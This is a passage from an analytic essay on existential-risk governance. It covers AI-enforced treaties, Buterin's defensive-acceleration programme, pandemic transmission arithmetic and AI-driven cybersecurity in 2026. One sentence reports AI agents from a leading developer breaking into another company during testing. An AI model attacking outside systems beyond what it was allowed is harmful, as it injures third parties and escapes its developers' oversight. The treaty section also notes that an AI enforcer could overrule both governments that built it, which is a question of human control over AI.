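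The argument depends on software being easier to keep unchanged than human institutions. Institutions drift because their members die and successors read the rules differently, while an AI can store exact copies of itself, compare them and repair any that have changed. If each copy independently has a one in 10,000 chance of becoming corrupted in a year, and the system restores the majority version annually, the chance that a corrupted majority takes over within a million years is about 3% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. The system could also keep copies of the original arbiter and ask them what the treaty meant, instead of leaving later judges to reinterpret an old text.

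The weak point is that copying also preserves any mistakes in the original, and comparing the copies won't reveal a flaw they all share. Finnveden and colleagues describe what would be possible, for bad goals as well as good ones, and don't claim that anyone should do it.

This longevity is the most attractive feature of an AI-enforced treaty for existential security, since no human agreement has come close to matching it. But the treaty's terms would reflect the balance of power when states signed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that tested a device before 1967, and its members extended it indefinitely in 1995. India first tested in 1974 and never accepted this division. If an unbeatable enforcer had applied the rule to every country, the five recognised states would have kept their privilege for as long as the enforcer lasted, however much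 the world changed.

A treaty that divided computing power 70 to 30 between the United States and its rivals could have the same effect. States would do better to make only a few prohibitions permanent, such as the ban on building a rival superintelligence, and leave the distribution of chips and wealth open to renegotiation. Even then, the states that gain from the original terms will have little reason to agree to new ones. Human treaties have often changed because a rising power threatened to leave, and that threat would not be credible under a perfect enforcer.

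### When a treaty really enforces itself

Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if each party prefers to keep it as long as the others do, even without an outsider to compel them. Suppose an arms-control treaty is worth 5 a year to each state, cheating brings a one-time gain of 40, and the treaty ends as soon as anyone cheats. A state that expects the treaty to last more than eight years does better by complying. An AI inspector could make such a treaty possible by promptly showing all parties when it had been broken. The only penalty would be that the other states ended their restraint too.

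| Arrangement | What the AI does | Who makes cheating costly | Is it self-enforcing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector that reports a verdict | Detects violations | Other states, by ending their own restraint | Yes, if losing the treaty is a large enough penalty |
| Several national AIs as arbiters | Decide whether someone broke the rules | The states that agreed to act on the decision | Only if those states want to act |
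| Chips that need a joint licence | Checks compliance before renewal | Whoever holds the licence keys | Until a state can make its own chips |
| Consensus-1 | Runs the systems that both states depend on | The AI | No, the AI is a new enforcer |

The word is misleading for a system like Consensus-1, because the states would keep the treaty only because they could no longer break it, whether or not they still wanted to keep it. Such a system might be the only kind that works when cheating could bring a decisive victory, since ending the treaty is no penalty for a state that has already won. But if two governments gave an AI enough power to stop either of them, it could also stop both, even if they agreed to end the treaty.

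## Defensive technology as an alternative to enforcement

Inspection, policing and treaties are meant to stop dangerous acts. A rival proposal is to make those acts less harmful. If buildings filtered viruses out of the air and software had few flaws to exploit, an attack could fail even if every inspector missed it.

The best-known version of this approach is defensive acceleration, or d/acc. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set it out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He argues that people should speed up the development of technologies that make defence easier rather than attack, and that spread power rather than concentrate it.

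### Why defence might protect freedom

Buterin thinks the two goals support each other. With secure software, governments have less reason to invade people's privacy to catch hackers, and with fast vaccines they have less reason to police people who spread a disease. Where attack is easy, he expects either repeated catastrophe or a protector who takes permanent control. He points to Switzerland, whose mountains helped it stay free, and to the Eurasian steppe, where nothing stopped an army on horseback. These examples are weak evidence, since the Netherlands is free despite being flat, but his reasoning seems sound.

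His follow-up post, *d/acc* (2025), cites Bostrom's freedom tag as an example of the centralised safety he wants to avoid. He objects that the central authority is often the source of the danger. He gives two examples from Covid: governments funded virus research that may have started the pandemic, though this is unproven, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the disease spreads through the air. An enforcer that was similarly slow to correct an error would impose that error on everyone.

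Buterin's optimism rests partly on past successes against smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer. In each case one generation of technology caused a problem and a later one fixed it, because people organised to make that happen. Those problems grew over decades, which left time for a second attempt, but an engineered pandemic might not allow one.

He accepts a version of this criticism for AI. If superintelligence is only a few years away, he writes, speeding up good technology is not enough, and somebody also has to slow down the bad. He would start with legal liability, including for the owners of any equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe. This would give them a reason to secure it.

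### Watchers that watch each other

Similar ideas predate the name. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann look for ways to reduce existential risk without a central authority. They reject top-down surveillance because it tends to lead to abuse, and they think also letting citizens watch the watchers would restrain abuse but destroy privacy. They prefer an automatic network that reveals nothing to any human until someone crosses an agreed line. William Binney, then a senior NSA official, built an early system of this kind called ThinThread, which kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The agency cancelled it shortly before the September 11 attacks.

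Peterson and colleagues describe an "active shield" for advanced nanotechnology, a worldwide network of defensive machines that monitor one another and act immediately against any that malfunction. The designs would be open, and every country would switch the shield on at the same moment. Engineers could prepare it early because they can simulate such machines well before anyone can build them.

Although the active shield would be built in a decentralised way, Peterson and colleagues say it would maintain an "effective monopoly of force", which seems very similar to one of Bostrom's singletons. They also think that preventing biological attacks outright would take about as much monitoring as a pervasive surveillance state, and that defending against them is much more achievable.

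### Stopping a pandemic with partial measures

Pandemics are the best case for defence because no single measure has to work perfectly. If each person with a new virus infects three others on average, its reproduction number is 3. The outbreak grows while this number is above 1 and dies out once it stays below 1.

Suppose cleaner air cuts transmission by 40%, which brings the number down to 1.8. Then suppose 60% of people wear good masks when there is a warning and stay home when they test positive, and that this makes each of them 60% less likely to catch the virus and 60% less likely to pass it on. Each of these people contributes 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, as much to the spread as before. The other 40% of people contribute as much as ever. Overall transmission falls to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.16, or about half. Neither measure is enough alone, but together they bring the number to 0.9:

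| Measures | Virus that starts at 3 | Starts at 6 | Starts at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner air only (40% cut) | 1.8 | 3.6 | 7.2 |
| Masks and staying home only (60% of people) | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Both | 0.9 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Both, but 90% of people take part | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Both, but air cleaning cuts transmission by 80% | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

At a reproduction number of 0.9, a thousand infections lead to roughly 8,000 more before the outbreak ends. At 1.5, cases multiply more than fiftyfold in ten rounds of infection. Buterin imagines an outbreak ending in a similar way in 2042, when a virus far worse than Covid disappears in two months because the air is already filtered and 60% of people follow basic advice. The table assumes that people mix at random and that the measures work independently, so real outbreaks would not match its figures exactly. It shows that the same effort would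 fail against a virus as contagious as measles.

The evidence for the individual measures is uneven. The largest trial of masks, which Jason Abaluck and his colleagues ran in 600 villages in Bangladesh during the Covid pandemic, raised proper mask-wearing from 13% to 42% of people. Confirmed symptomatic infections fell by about 9%, a real effect but a much smaller one than the one assumed in the table. Well-fitted respirators filter far better than the cloth and surgical masks in the trial, though people have to be willing to wear them.

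Cleaner air has the advantage that people don't have to remember to do anything. A study of more than 10,000 classrooms in Italy's Marche region found at least 74% less Covid transmission in those with mechanical ventilation. It was not a randomised trial, and schools that can afford ventilation may differ in other ways.

Far-UVC light could do more. At a wavelength of about 222 nanometres, it kills microbes but barely penetrates the outer layer of skin, so lamps can shine in occupied rooms. Ewan Eadie and colleagues reported in 2022 that such lamps cut airborne bacteria in a room-sized chamber by 98%, equivalent to 184 air changes an hour, compared with perhaps six in a hospital ward. But the lamps produce some ozone, and cleaning the air in a chamber is not the same as preventing infections. In a randomised trial of germicidal ultraviolet devices in Australian care homes, published in 2025,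 infections fell by about 9% on the main measure, which could have been due to chance. Residents may have caught many infections in rooms that had no device. If half of all transmission happens in untreated rooms, even an 80% cut elsewhere reduces the total by only 40%.

Early detection gives other defensive measures more time to work. Laboratories can sequence all the genetic material in a city's wastewater and look for any sequence that is becoming more common, including one from a virus nobody has seen before. If cases double every three days, finding an outbreak at a tenth of the size it would otherwise have reached gives about ten days' extra warning. The gain could be much larger against a virus like HIV, which spreads for years before people fall ill.

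Vaccines are the last defense to arrive in a pandemic. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence, but the first Western approvals took until December 2020. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the wait to 100 days. That would still be too slow by itself, because an outbreak of a thousand cases that doubled every three days would in principle infect everyone in the world in about ten weeks. If other measures stretched the doubling time to thirty days, there would be only about 10,000 cases when the vaccine arrived.

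None of this is expensive compared with a pandemic. In 2021 the White House proposed spending $65 billion over seven to ten years on vaccines, tests, monitoring and protective equipment. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers had estimated that Covid would cost the United States $16 trillion. On those figures, the programme would be worthwhile if it had even a 1 in 245 chance of preventing a repeat. A government could also give essential workers reusable respirators to keep food, water and power running during a much deadlier pandemic. At about $30 each, 100 million would cost $3 billion.

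### What happens when both sides invest more

AI will help attackers as well as defenders, so the success of a defensive strategy depends on which side gains more. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue that in some contests extra investment by both sides favors the attacker at first and the defender later. Software is one of their main examples.

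In a simple model, a program has 20 serious flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, and each finds the same share of them. The defender fixes every flaw he finds, but the attacker needs to find only one that the defender has missed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Chance that the attacker has a way in |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% |
| 50% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 85% |
| 99% | 18% |
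| 99.9% | 2% |

Better tools make the program much less safe until attackers and defenders each find half the flaws, and safer after that. So a rise in attacks doesn't prove that AI favours attackers in the long run. It might only mean that each side currently finds about half the flaws.

The results at the end of the table assume that defenders fix the flaws they find. If each side finds 99% of the flaws but the defender gets only 90% of the fixes installed, the attacker's chance of success rises back to 90%. The model also leaves out the flaws that new code introduces. The defender's advantage may not carry over to biology, because nobody can fix a vulnerability in the human body as quickly as one in software.

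### Cybersecurity in 2026

Events in 2026 tested this approach. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) report in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by March, Anthropic had found that its Mythos model could hack about as well as a nation-state. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which they describe as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to companies and open-source groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could find flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

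Anthropic said Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of them. That figure was bound to rise, since maintainers had only just heard about many of the flaws, but it shows that AI had made flaws easier to find but not to fix.

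The Chinese company Moonshot AI instead left advanced offensive hacking out of the training data for its Kimi 3.1 model. Buterin supported this, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*, because he thinks restricting what a model can do is much less harmful than restricting who can use it. He fears a society where people's access to AI depends on their credentials and nationality. Project Glasswing restricts who can use a model, and a small hospital or a poor country's power company is unlikely to be among the first to get access.

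iProUP also reports the best available measure of the defenders' head start. In July, British and American government testers gave Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3, which anyone can download, a score of 32.2% on ExploitBench, a test of offensive hacking. The leading closed American models averaged 76.2%. So the models that developers could still restrict were well ahead of those they couldn't. The scores don't show how many months that lead would last, or how much of it defenders used.

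Some of the year's worst attacks came from inside the leading developers. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had a similar incident. Choosing customers carefully does not stop a model from attacking other companies while its developer is testing it.

Faridi, in *Ethereum Co-Founder Vitalik Buterin Argues AI Is Undermining Crypto Security Assumptions*, reports that Buterin told an Ethereum conference in November that AI was invalidating old assumptions about security, such as the belief that software contains only a moderate number of undiscovered flaws. A month later, US security agencies issued a statement on recent advances in cryptography, and eight large technology companies joined the government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum encryption, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, expected AI to keep gaining abilities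 that nobody had considered in advance, though he said the situation was not yet clear. Replacing the encryption on most of the world's computers would likely leave old machines exposed for years.

Buterin still thinks defenders will win. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that in September he called cybersecurity "naturally defense-favoring", provided that developers change how they work. His main hope is formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program does what its designers specified. This used to be too laborious for most software, but AI can now write many of the proofs. Verification would help defenders by eliminating whole classes of flaw.

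A security proof shows only that a system meets a particular definition of "secure." Buterin admits that such a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still omit something important. COINTURK's *Buterin ileri düzey yapay zeka ile doğrulanmış yazılımın kripto güvenliğinde dönüştürücü rol* notes that verified systems can also fail because of a wrong assumption or a hardware flaw.

The bigger obstacle to secure software may be getting anyone to use it. Peterson and colleagues note that researchers have known most of the techniques for building largely secure systems since the 1960s and 1970s, but the industry still built trillions of dollars' worth of software on insecure foundations. They expect that a major breach would make people spend even more on familiar methods that don't work, because untested ones would look too risky in an emergency. They would rather grow secure systems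 inside existing ones and gradually replace the old ones, much as building codes require owners to strengthen old buildings against earthquakes when they renovate.

In 2026, defenders gained access to better search tools than most criminals had, but they found far more flaws than they could quickly fix, so it is doubtful that they gained a lead in security. Both sides were probably moving down the model's table, and nobody knows whether they had passed the middle.

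### Attacks that nobody can afford to stop

Defensive technology can fail completely if some attacks have no workable defence. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, asks how a civilisation can make itself safe enough for the power that science gives it. He worries about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources cause a catastrophe. None is known today. He thinks people will probably discover some if research continues under present institutions, and that superintelligence would bring them sooner.

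Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what else exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may not harm another that is already immune, and long-range missiles would have mattered less if someone had built good missile defences first. This point supports Buterin, because it means defences can make a deadly recipe harmless.

But Nielsen also thinks there may be "dominant" recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against in any environment. One example would be an easy way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he finds this implausible. He takes self-replicating machines more seriously, since living things have already transformed the planet by copying themselves. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to suppress the research that leads to it. Mirror bacteria may be a real example, because little could stop them in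 the wild.

Nielsen admits that his belief in such recipes rests more on intuition than on a detailed argument. He suspects that physicists and chemists share it more often than economists do because they have a better feel for what might still be undiscovered in the physical world. He may be right, but intuition is a weak basis for either building a world surveillance system or ruling one out.

The best reply is that a catastrophe doesn't have to end humanity. In a 2020 article on defence in depth, Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg divided the path to extinction into three steps. A disaster has to start, spread across the world, and kill even the last survivors. The risk of extinction is the product of the three probabilities. If each is 10%, the risk is 0.1%, and halving any one of them halves the risk. An enforcer mainly lowers the first probability. Clean air and vaccines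 lower the second, and food stocks, refuges and local production lower the third.

Resilience matters for Bostrom's hypothesis because his threshold for devastation falls far short of extinction. It could make many of his black balls terrible disasters rather than existential catastrophes. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin expects most deaths in a nuclear war to come from broken supply chains, so communities that could feed and power themselves would save many lives.

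Resilience also has limits. Survivors who rebuild will eventually rediscover whatever destroyed their civilisation, and the society they build may be a tyranny. A hostile superintelligence could hunt down people in refuges, and Buterin doubts that even Mars would be safe from one. Recovery also doesn't help the people who die. Only people who care solely about the very long future have reason to be fairly relaxed about a catastrophe that kills a billion people and spares the rest.

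### How much coordination defence needs

Defence needs less agreement than enforcement because it still works when some people refuse to take part. A country's air filters work just as well if a neighbour installs none, but one country that refuses inspection can undermine a ban for everyone. In the pandemic example, the outbreak died out even though 40% of people ignored the advice.

Defensive technology still has a free-rider problem. A restaurant owner pays for clean air, but much of the benefit goes to people his customers would otherwise have infected later. Widely used open-source software may depend on one unpaid volunteer. Buterin has worked for years on ways to fund such public goods without a central planner, and he finds faults in each. One method became a popularity contest, and another favoured people with friends among the judges. Ordinary taxes and building codes might work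 better, though they would be less decentralised.

For AI, Buterin goes much further. If liability were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a permit each week. The permit would cover every chip or none, so no government could exempt its own army. *d/acc* presents this as a way to give defences more time to develop. It may well be a good idea, but it needs a worldwide agreement on chip design, inspections to enforce it and three institutions that everybody trusts. Buterin's least centralised programme therefore still includes a small central enforcer. In December 2026 he also called for international oversight while arguing against a plan for one supposedly safe company to gain a decisive lead in AI, according to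 EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*.

Defensive technology helps most with Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, where a few people can cause mass destruction, but only if the weapon is something like a virus or a computer attack. It offers little against nuclear bombs made of household goods, apart from spreading people out. It can make arms races more dangerous, because a state with a very good missile shield, or a secret vaccine against its own pathogen, may feel safer about striking first. Sharing the defence with rivals removes most of that temptation, which is a good argument for Buterin's preference for open designs. Technology can also change the incentives behind damage that builds up from many small acts, as cheap solar power shows, though governments had to subsidise solar for decades first.

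Defensive technology offers almost no protection against dangers that nobody suspects. A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroyed the Earth would leave no survivors to rebuild, and speeding up research, even with good intentions, would make that experiment happen sooner.
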